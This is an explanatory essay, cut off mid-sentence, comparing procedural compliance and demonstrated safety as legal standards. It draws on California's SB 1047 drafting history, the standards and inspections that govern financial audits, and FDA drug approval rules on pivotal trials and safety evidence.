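# Procedural compliance and demonstrated safety as legal standards for AI

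## What can a law ask for when it asks for assurance that something is safe?

Procedural compliance and demonstrated safety are two ways of meeting a legal duty to keep a product from doing harm. In procedural compliance, a company meets the duty by properly carrying out specified steps, such as tests, reviews and reports, whatever they reveal about the product's safety. To meet a standard of demonstrated safety, the company has to show with evidence that the risk from a particular product is below an accepted level. Most regimes for dangerous products mix the two, and hardly any demand proof in the strict sense. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have had to choose a mixture for the most capable AI systems, even though there is no settled way yet to measure the risks of these systems.

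### Four kinds of duty

Suppose a legislature wants fewer people to fall off ladders. It has at least four ways to write the rule.

A law can prescribe a test. For example, it could require every ladder maker to hang a 200-kilogram weight from the middle rung of a sample ladder for one minute, and let the maker sell the design if the rung holds. An inspector can check compliance from a record sheet. But the rule only guards against failures the test can detect. A ladder that passes may still slide on a wet floor, and a maker who knows this can sell it without breaking the rule.

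A law can also require each maker to publish a safety policy and follow it. The legislature then needs to know very little about ladders, which helps when a technology changes quickly. But unless the law also sets a minimum, a maker can promise very little. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this objection to SB 53, the AI law that California passed in 2025. The group argued that nothing in the law prevents a large developer from publishing a policy of doing essentially nothing, and that a developer that regrets a commitment can drop it by publishing a new version.

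Reasonable care, the default standard of negligence law, means taking the precautions that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A ladder maker's duty covers the risk of a wet floor, because a sensible maker would have thought of it. A court usually decides whether the maker did enough only after somebody has fallen, so the maker finds out late. The duty also concerns only conduct, so a maker who took every sensible precaution has met it even if the ladder collapses.

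Finally, the legislature can require the maker to show that the risk is below a set level, say fewer than one collapse per hundred thousand ladders in ten years of ordinary use. The maker's conduct then matters only as evidence. A firm that ran every customary test but still cannot show that the risk is low enough may not sell its ladders. This is the pure form of demonstrated safety. Unlike the legislature's other options, it requires a chosen level of risk and a method of measuring against it.

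### Standard, confidence and burden

People arguing about these duties tend to conflate three things. The standard is what has to be true of the ladder or of its maker's conduct. Confidence is how sure somebody has to be that the standard is met. The burden is the duty to bring the evidence, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

A safety standard is separate from the confidence required that a product meets it. Suppose the standard is that fewer than one ladder in a hundred from a production run breaks under the test load. The maker picks *n* ladders at random, loads them, and none breaks. If the true breakage rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.01, the maker needs 0.99^*n* to be no more than 0.05, which takes 299 ladders. With the same standard, 99% confidence takes 459. Tightening the standard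 to one in a thousand, at 95% confidence, would take nearly 3,000.

"Reasonable assurance" means a high level of confidence, short of certainty, in some stated conclusion, though its exact legal meaning differs by field. The phrase doesn't specify the conclusion, so laws that use it can require very different things. One law could require reasonable assurance that a ladder will not collapse, and another merely that somebody tested it as prescribed.

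The burden of proof matters most when evidence is limited. A maker who must show that a ladder is safe before selling it cannot sell it while its safety is in doubt, whereas an injured buyer who must show that the ladder was defective gets no compensation if the defect is in doubt. TechEquity, an advocacy organisation, wants AI developers to carry the burden of demonstrating "that their tools do not create harm". In 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a passage on the dilemma legislators face, which warned that early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly.

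### The models and the harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so several US state laws use training computation as a proxy and cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A safety evaluation tests what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does once somebody has worked around its safeguards. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model gives a novice real help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

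The harms at issue are catastrophes, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives a typical list. It covers mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model conducts the attack or supplies precise instructions for it. The bill covers the same levels of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it. It includes other harms of comparable severity but excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A state working group reported in 2025, in a passage that Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted, that the evidence for both weapons risks and loss of control had grown.

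### California's SB 1047

The bill SB 1047 brought the question of assurance to AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and legislators rewrote its central test several times over the next six months.

The March version of the bill centred on a "positive safety determination". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that could enable a listed catastrophe in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. It counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. The developer had to allow a margin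 for safety and certify its determination under penalty of perjury. The burden was therefore on the developer to establish that the capability was absent, with whatever confidence "reasonably exclude" required.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it then had to maintain cybersecurity, be able to shut the model down, write a safety protocol, and test the model's capabilities after training. It had to withhold the model only if an unreasonable risk remained. Making the determination exempted a developer from these duties, a point missing from much of the later argument.

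CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected at once that developers would have to certify safety under threat of perjury when the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". In effect, developers would have to prove a negative. The complaint has a real basis, because a test can show that a dangerous capability exists, but a test that finds none shows only that these testers did not find one with the methods and time they had. An April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and kept the same legal test.

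The substantive change to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came in the text of 5 June. A developer no longer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, but had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to one. The standard and the burden stayed the same, and only the wording about confidence changed. Legislators also added a definition, which states only that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This refutes the claim that the bill demanded proof, but leaves open how far below practical certainty a developer could stop. The definition gives no probability and does not refer to how auditors or engineers use the phrase.

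Other clauses in the June text did more to make the duty manageable. A developer could claim the exemption by comparison, if its model would be no more capable in general than one that already had the exemption or one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer that made an error in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing. A risk or weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards body, had already identified it. Even at its most demanding, the bill therefore judged the developer's showing partly by what others in the field knew how to look for.

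The chamber also objected that a developer had to judge the model before training it but could not test a model that did not exist, and that this "perpetual catch-22" would prevent the training of frontier models altogether. That conclusion does not follow, because the text let a developer train without an exemption if it adopted the safeguards. But the complaint about timing was sound, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted it in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee's amendments abolished the exemption. They also changed the standard, so that the developer's protocol and tests now had to give reasonable assurance that the model did not pose "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". A model with dangerous knowledge could still pass if the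 safeguards around it were good enough. The committee did not think this a heavy demand, since the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

In August, amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not foresee every harm. This was a larger change than the one in June because it moved the standard from confidence in a conclusion about the model to how the developer behaves.

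The bill that reached the governor included elements of all four kinds of duty. It required developers to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm, using tests they chose themselves and recorded in enough detail for others to repeat. They had to follow their own written protocol and submit to a yearly outside audit. They had to take reasonable care over safeguards. They also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which is a standard about the model, although the bill set no numerical threshold for it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

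A developer that followed its protocol could still have been found to have taken too little care. The final text made four considerations "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Developers would also have had to file a yearly statement that included an assessment of the risk that their protocol might be insufficient. But to obtain a penalty, the attorney general would have had to bring a civil action and prove the violation, so the developer would normally have won a doubtful case.

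### The argument over the wording

Supporters of SB 1047 thought that critics who called its standard impossible had misread it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people treated reasonable assurance as proof that nothing would ever go wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) makes the same point about a letter from researchers at the California Institute of Technology, which called the required confidence "virtually impossible" even though the bill already said it did not require practical certainty. Brookings conceded to critics that developers find it difficult to draw out everything a frontier model can do, and that good practice for doing so was still developing.

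A broader defense of the June wording is that other fields already use the phrase "reasonable assurance." Auditors give reasonable assurance about company accounts, and nuclear regulators make findings of reasonable assurance before they license a reactor. Nobody treats either as proof. On this account, professionals in those fields carry out accepted tests and somebody competent judges the results good enough, and an AI developer would have had to do the same.

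Brookings judged that the August change probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". Reasonable assurance likely called for more care and more confidence, but reasonable care has centuries of precedent behind it. The loss of rigor is plausible but hard to check, because the June wording never became law and no court had to interpret it. The gain in certainty is only partly right. Lawyers know what kind of inquiry reasonable care involves, but old cases about carts and machinery are little help in deciding how many weeks of testing for bioweapons knowledge are enough. Mowshowitz preferred reasonable care to a government checklist or to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. But he warned that if courts judge what is reasonable by what the industry usually does, and the industry is reckless, the standard will be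 low.

The August amendments also delayed most enforcement by allowing civil penalties against developers over their safety duties only once there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text kept injunctions as a separate remedy, so Brookings overstated the change when it said the amendments prevented any earlier lawsuit. Calvin called the standard for an injunction high but reachable.

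The bill passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate the next day, by 29 votes to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, but he did not discuss whether the law should require assurance or care from them.

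The veto therefore left the argument from other fields untested. That argument depends on whether auditors, drug regulators and nuclear engineers reach assurance by running accepted tests and judging the results, and on whether the tests available for an AI model could support the same kind of judgement.

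## How do auditors reach reasonable assurance about a company's accounts?

Company auditors run accepted tests and judge whether the results are good enough, as the argument for SB 1047's June wording assumed. But the tests are meant to support a conclusion about the accounts, so an auditor who completes every test and still cannot support that conclusion is not allowed to give a clean opinion.

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm examines them and gives investors and lenders an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established, writes the standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Its current general standard, *AS 1000*, describes reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance".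 The auditor obtains it by reducing audit risk to "an appropriately low level". Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion when the statements contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter.

Many other countries base their audits on international standards. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, has almost the same definition and explains that it stops short of certainty because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". Neither standard puts a number on "high" or "low".

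*AS 1000* replaced the older AS 1015, which had warned that the auditor "is not an insurer" and that a misstatement discovered later did not by itself prove a bad audit. Accounting firms wanted to keep the warning because they feared investors would otherwise expect too much. The PCAOB dropped it but explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the meaning of reasonable assurance had not changed, and that a properly performed audit could still miss a material misstatement. The international standard keeps a similar warning.

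### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor is checking the accounts of a furniture maker that reports a profit of $40 million and values its inventory at $100 million. The auditor first decides how large an error would matter. Under the international standard, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor might set the threshold at $2 million. The audit then doesn't aim to find smaller errors unless they add up to a material amount or matter for another reason, such as hiding a payment to a director.

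The auditor next assesses risk by studying the business and asking where the accounts are likely to be wrong. Cash in a bank is easy to check, but the value of unsold chairs is harder to check because it depends on whether customers still want them. Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would contain a material misstatement if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or catch such a misstatement. The furniture maker may have two employees count the stock each quarter, and the auditor can test this control by watching a count or examining past count sheets. At most large American public companies, the auditor also gives a separate opinion on whether such controls work.

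The auditor then tests the figures directly, for instance by going to the warehouse and looking for the chairs. Detection risk is the chance that these tests miss a material misstatement that exists. Of the three risks, it is the only one that the auditor can change by doing more work. Auditors often relate the risks as follows:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and judges the inherent risk of the stock figure to be 80% and the control risk 50%. Before any direct testing, the figure has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of being materially wrong, so detection risk can be at most 0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5%.

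That limit determines the size of the sample. If the company has overstated its stock by $2 million, then 2% of the dollars on its stock list have no goods behind them. The auditor can pick *n* of the listed dollars at random and look for the item that each belongs to. Assume for simplicity that the bad entries are wholly fictitious and that the auditor always notices when goods are missing. The chance that all *n* picks miss the problem is 0.98^*n*, the same calculation as for the ladders. To bring it down to 12.5%, the auditor needs 103 picks. The number changes with what the auditor finds out about the company's controls:

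| Control risk | Risk of misstatement before direct testing | Highest acceptable detection risk | Picks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 31.25% | 58 |
| 50% | 40% | 12.5% | 103 |
| 100% | 80% | 6.25% | 138 |

Lowering the materiality threshold has a larger effect. With control risk at 50%, halving it from $2 million to $1 million raises the number of picks from 103 to 207.

These figures are less exact than they look because the 80% and the 50% are judgments, although the sampling arithmetic is sound. If the auditor rates control risk at 50% when the controls are useless, 103 picks leave an audit risk of about 10%, double the target. IFAC's standard treats the formula as an optional aid and describes risk assessment as "a matter of professional judgment, rather than a matter capable of precise measurement".

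The calculation also assumes that a test will detect any misstatement in the items it covers. IFAC warns that tests can fail when people set out to deceive. Auditors have no power of search, are not expected to be experts in forgery, and may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. If managers and a supplier have colluded to forge delivery notes, examining 1,000 notes instead of 103 may not reveal the fraud.

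At the end of the audit, the auditor weighs the evidence, including any errors that the company has refused to correct, and forms an opinion. *AS 1000* allows a clean opinion only if the auditor has followed the PCAOB's standards and has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts present the company's position fairly. If the evidence falls short, the auditor must qualify the opinion, decline to give one or resign. In the rare case that a required procedure would not work, the international standard requires the auditor to replace it with another that achieves the same aim. An auditor cannot skip a procedure that has no alternative merely because it is difficult or expensive.

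### An opinion about what?

The furniture maker's auditor concludes only that the accounts fairly follow a particular set of accounting rules. IFAC's standard states that the opinion does not assure anyone that the company will remain viable or that its managers run it well.

This narrowness lets auditors reach their conclusion. Accounting rules cover in detail when a company may count a sale, how it should value old stock and which debts it must disclose. The rules leave room for argument, especially over estimates, but they give the auditor a standard set outside the company to measure the accounts against.

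It is easier to see why such benchmarks matter when accountants give opinions on other subjects, such as a company's report on its greenhouse gas emissions. The IAASB, the board that writes the international auditing standards, governs this work through *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion about something measured against criteria, and it distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion, for example that the emissions figures are fairly stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggested the figures were materially wrong.

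Accountants also offer agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out checks agreed in advance and report what they found. The IAASB does not class this as assurance, because the accountant draws no overall conclusion. A law that required an AI developer only to run named tests and publish the results would therefore require something that accountants do not count as even limited assurance. Requiring developers to hire an outside auditor does not guarantee assurance either, so the value of Illinois's audit duty for AI developers will depend on what the auditor has to conclude and against which criteria.

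### How often auditors fall short

The PCAOB inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year. An audit counts as deficient on the most widely used measure if, when the firm signed its opinion, it had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support it. The latest reports, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026, cover inspections carried out in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms:

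| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Their combined rate of deficient audits fell from 20% to 8% in a year. The PCAOB found a higher rate across all the firms it inspected, with 39% of audits deficient in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). For audits of brokerage firms, the rate was 66% in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

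Inspectors mostly choose the audits they think most likely to have problems, so these rates do not estimate how often audits in general fall short. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that, from 2023 to 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of the 139 EY audits they chose for risk (28%), but in only 4 of the 48 they chose at random or for a special review (8%).

An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. In one of EY's three deficient audits in 2025, a technology company had recorded no tax liability on certain foreign earnings, saying it planned to keep them invested abroad. The auditors asked managers about the plans but did nothing else to check that the plans existed. The company may well have been telling the truth, but the inspectors found that EY had no adequate basis for believing it.

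The profession emphasises that deficiencies rarely lead to corrected accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 resulted in a restatement. This is somewhat reassuring, but the true number of wrong accounts could be higher. PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its managers or books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. Even in this old and heavily regulated field, the regulator can measure how well auditors do their work much better than it can measure how often their opinions are right.

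It is also unclear how much of the latest improvement is real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate down to between 14% and 17%, rather than 8%, and that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. He suspects that the regulator has become softer. He notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced most of its board and cut its budget, and that firms can challenge draft findings in private, but he concedes that his suspicion rests on speculation about a confidential process. A change in the kinds of audit selected could also have lowered the rates, but EY's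 split between risk-based, random and special selections was identical in 2024 and 2025, so a shift towards random selection cannot explain the fall there.

Some of the inspectors' most serious criticisms concern a firm's quality control. By law, the PCAOB keeps these secret for a year and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* (Ho, 2025) reported that criticisms from the 2020 inspection of EY became public in March 2025.

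### United States v. Simon

Inspectors look for auditors who did less than the standards require. A case is harder when auditors can show that they followed professional practice but the accounts still misled people. In *United States v. Simon*, Judge Friendly (1969) upheld the criminal convictions of three such auditors. They worked for Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, a leading accounting firm, and had certified the 1962 accounts of Continental Vending Machine Corporation.

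Continental's president, Harold Roth, had been using the company's cash to pay for his stock market dealings. The money went to him through Valley, an affiliated lender that he ran. By the time the auditors signed in February 1963, Valley owed Continental about $3.9 million and could not repay it, because Roth could not repay Valley. The auditors knew this but agreed to treat the debt as a sound asset if Roth put up security. He and his family pledged securities that the auditors valued at just under $3 million. About 80% of these were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose their value just when Continental needed them.

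A footnote to the accounts described the debt as secured by "marketable securities". It did not mention Roth's borrowing or identify the securities. It also reduced the amount to be covered by about $1 million that Continental owed Valley, which the auditors later admitted was an error. Continental mailed the accounts to shareholders on 20 February. Five days later the securities were worth $395,000, and within the week the government had padlocked the plant.

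At trial, eight eminent accountants testified for the defence that, apart from the subtraction, the footnote was consistent with generally accepted standards. Seven of them thought it would have been inappropriate to disclose Roth's borrowing at all. The defence asked the judge to instruct the jury that it could convict only if the accounts were unfair under accepted accounting principles and the auditors had wilfully disregarded professional standards. The judge refused and told the jury to consider whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented Continental's position and, if they did not, whether the auditors had acted in good faith. He said that compliance with professional standards was "evidence which may be very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive".

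Friendly agreed, even though he thought the government's expert witnesses "hardly compared" with those of the defence. He reasoned that accounting principles tell an accountant what to do in the usual case, where there is no cause to doubt that a company's affairs are being honestly conducted, but these auditors had learned that the company was not being run honestly. In his view, if a clean opinion did not at least imply that, as far as the auditors knew, insiders had not looted the company, the public's reliance on it would be "a snare and a delusion".

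In *Simon*, the jury had to find that the defendants knew the statement was false and meant to mislead, and the defendants knew most of the damaging facts. The case therefore does not show that careful auditors are liable whenever accounts turn out to be wrong. Friendly also stressed that the defence experts had not pointed to a specific rule that settled what the auditors had to disclose. They had testified only that an honest auditor could have judged the omitted facts unimportant. The ruling leaves open how much protection a precise rule would have given, but it prevents a profession from deciding by its customs alone what the public may take its opinions to mean. The final text of SB 1047 would have given a developer's safety protocol a weight similar to that of professional customs in *Simon*.

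### Who pays the auditor

An auditor works for investors and creditors, but the company being audited pays the bill. In the Federal Register, the PCAOB lists some of the resulting pressures, which include avoiding conflict with managers, finishing before the company's filing deadline and selling the client other services. Even an honest auditor who hopes for a clean result may give way to them by looking harder for evidence that supports the managers' account than for evidence against it.

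The best-known example is Enron, an energy trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years, partly by moving debts and losses into partnerships that its finance chief controlled. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had given Enron's accounts clean opinions throughout. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

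Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the PCAOB, ending a system in which the profession largely inspected itself. It made a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring and paying auditors. It barred auditors from keeping a client's books or selling it various other services, and it required the partner in charge of an audit to give up that role after five years. The act also bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

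The PCAOB now requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor does not meet this standard if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. More detailed rules cover investments, jobs and services, and large firms break them regularly. EY told PCAOB inspectors about 105 possible breaches in a 12-month period, affecting about 4% of its public-company audits. Seventy-three of the possible breaches concerned investments in companies that the firm audited, including 36 that involved a member of an audit team. EY reviewed the cases in which it was the lead auditor and decided that none had impaired its objectivity.

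The reforms changed who chooses the auditor, but the audited company still pays the fees. An auditor's wish to protect its past work can also threaten its independence. In *Simon*, Friendly found no ordinary commercial motive, since Continental was too small to pressure a major accounting firm and had probably become a nuisance to it. Prosecutors argued instead that the auditors wanted to hide the firm's failure to act on Roth's dealings in earlier years. Rotating the lead partner helps because a newcomer has less past work to defend, although the firm's reputation is still at stake.

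Similar doubts can arise about the inspectors. Kramer pointed out that the PCAOB's chair and his chief of staff had both worked at EY, as had the SEC official who could review a firm's appeal against a finding. EY's deficiency rate fell the most of any Big Four firm's in the 2025 inspections. Kramer had no evidence that any of the three had intervened for EY, but neither regulator had said whether its officials would have recused themselves from a challenge by the firm.

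## How is a drug approved without proof that it is safe?

Before a company may sell a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge what the drug will do to people who have not yet taken it, whereas auditors give opinions on accounts that describe the past. The company bears the burden of proof, but the FDA still approves drugs every year knowing that some will have dangerous side effects that nobody saw in the trials.

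### Grounds for refusal

In 1938, Congress first required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. In 1962, it also required the FDA to refuse any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, a change the Supreme Court described in a 1973 opinion.

The current section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lists the grounds on which the agency must refuse a drug. One procedural ground is that the company's investigations did not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. A company that leaves out a reasonably applicable test fails on this ground even if its drug is harmless. The statute does not name the tests, so a company's duty to test can grow as methods improve.

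The agency must also refuse approval if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, or if they "do not show that such drug is safe". A company can therefore carry out every test perfectly and still be refused approval because the results are bad or merely unclear. If no ground for refusal applies, the agency must approve the drug.

*Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an FDA draft guidance document, explains that all drugs have adverse effects, so the agency asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks when people use it as the label directs. The statute sets no maximum risk, and the acceptable level depends on the benefit. A cancer drug that kills one patient in a hundred may be safe in this sense if it saves twenty, but the same risk would rule out a headache pill. The finding of safety covers only the uses on the label, although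 doctors may lawfully prescribe the drug for others.

Congress defined the evidence needed to show a drug's benefit but wrote no matching definition for evidence of safety. The maker must show benefit with substantial evidence, which means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims.

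### From first trial to decision

Suppose a company has developed a daily pill for arthritis pain. It tests the pill on animals and sends the FDA the results with a plan for the first human trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects.

In phase 1, the company usually gives the pill to 20 to 80 people to find a tolerable dose and any obvious side effects. In phase 2, it gives the pill to up to several hundred arthritis patients to see whether the drug seems to work and what the common short-term harms are. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand patients and normally includes the pivotal trials, which the company uses to support its claim that the drug works.

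Arthritis pain rises and falls by itself, and people often feel better after swallowing any pill. A pivotal trial has to separate the drug's effect from these influences. The FDA's regulations, in the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, list what an adequate and well-controlled study needs:

- a clear objective and a description of how the researchers will analyse the results
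- a valid comparison with a control group
- a way of making sure that the patients have the disease
- a fair method of assigning patients to groups, ordinarily at random
- measures against bias, such as keeping patients and doctors from knowing who takes the drug
- reliable measurements of how patients respond
- an adequate analysis of the results

The company might give 750 patients the pill and 750 a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. It could instead compare its pill with an existing painkiller, but according to the regulation, similar results might mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Comparison with past patients is mainly for special cases, such as diseases with high and predictable death rates. Studies with no control group can provide useful safety data, but a company cannot rely on them alone to show that its drug works.

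These are rules of procedure, though the FDA can waive one of them for a particular trial. A company seeking a waiver has to explain why the rule does not reasonably apply and why the trial still yields substantial evidence. A trial that follows the rules on paper may also fail to count as evidence. The FDA gives the example of a randomised, placebo-controlled trial in which so many patients drop out that nobody can tell whether the remaining results are biased.

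The company then files an application with full reports of its studies. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The regulations allow another 180 days for a decision, which the company and the agency can agree to extend, and the agency's own target for most new drugs is ten months. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review the data, and inspectors can visit factories and trial sites. The agency may refuse an application that omits, without explanation, a study the company sponsored, which makes it harder to hide a failed trial. The review ends in an approval or a letter listing the deficiencies. A company that disagrees can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

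The drug company pays for its own trials and, through fees, for much of the FDA's review. But unlike a company hiring an auditor, it cannot choose its reviewer.

### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful pivotal trials because it read the statute's plural "investigations" literally. Since 1997 the statute has also let the agency accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence" if it determines, based on relevant science, that the two together are sufficient. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs most often had one supporting study.

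In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the norm. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The FDA kept the right to demand a second trial in some cases, for example if a drug has a vague mechanism or the first trial measured only a short-term outcome.

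Under the draft guidance, which followed in June, a company with one trial should have either a highly persuasive result or a strong source of confirmation, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. According to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, legal experts doubted whether the agency could ignore the two-trial standard altogether. The exception in the statute seems to call for a scientific judgement in each case, which the draft guidance preserves better than the February announcement did. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in late August 2026 and took comments until 22 September.

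Requiring one trial instead of two makes a useless drug more likely to pass. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of producing a result so favourable. A useless drug therefore passes one trial 250 times in 10,000 and two independent trials about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625).

Prasad and Makary give these figures, but patients need to know what share of the drugs that pass are useless, which depends on how many of the drugs that enter the trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. If one trial is required, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If two are required, 81 good drugs pass, along with an average of about 0.5 useless ones.

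| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among successes, one trial | Useless drugs among successes, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

In this example, requiring a second trial raises the share of good drugs that fail from 10% to 19%. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million.

They argue that the calculation applies to companies testing substances they barely understand. Companies now know far more about how a drug acts before phase 3, and the FDA looks at this evidence too. This would move a drug down the table, where the second trial matters less. But to replace a trial outright, confirmatory evidence would have to be so strong that a useless drug had only a 1 in 40 chance of producing it. Proof that a drug corrects the single faulty enzyme behind a disease might be nearly that strong.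 A plausible account of how a pill reduces inflammation would not be, since many drugs with plausible mechanisms fail in phase 3.

Prasad and Makary argue more convincingly that a second trial does not fix a bad design. Multiplying the probabilities accounts only for chance. If patients in both trials can guess from a side effect that they are on the real drug, both trials can produce the same wrong result. The FDA therefore considers two trials of different designs more persuasive than two identical ones. This problem supports requiring better trials much more strongly than it supports accepting fewer.

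The 2.5% convention isn't fixed either. Under the draft guidance, the agency may want a stricter threshold if there was little prior reason to think the drug would work, and it may accept a looser one for a deadly disease with no treatment. The agency reasons that wrongly rejecting a good drug is worse when patients have no other treatment.

### The rule of three

A second trial also adds patients in whom a side effect might appear. The FDA notes that a trial can be large enough to show that a drug works but too small or too short to show that it is safe.

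Suppose *n* patients take the arthritis pill and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with the ladders. The largest risk that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

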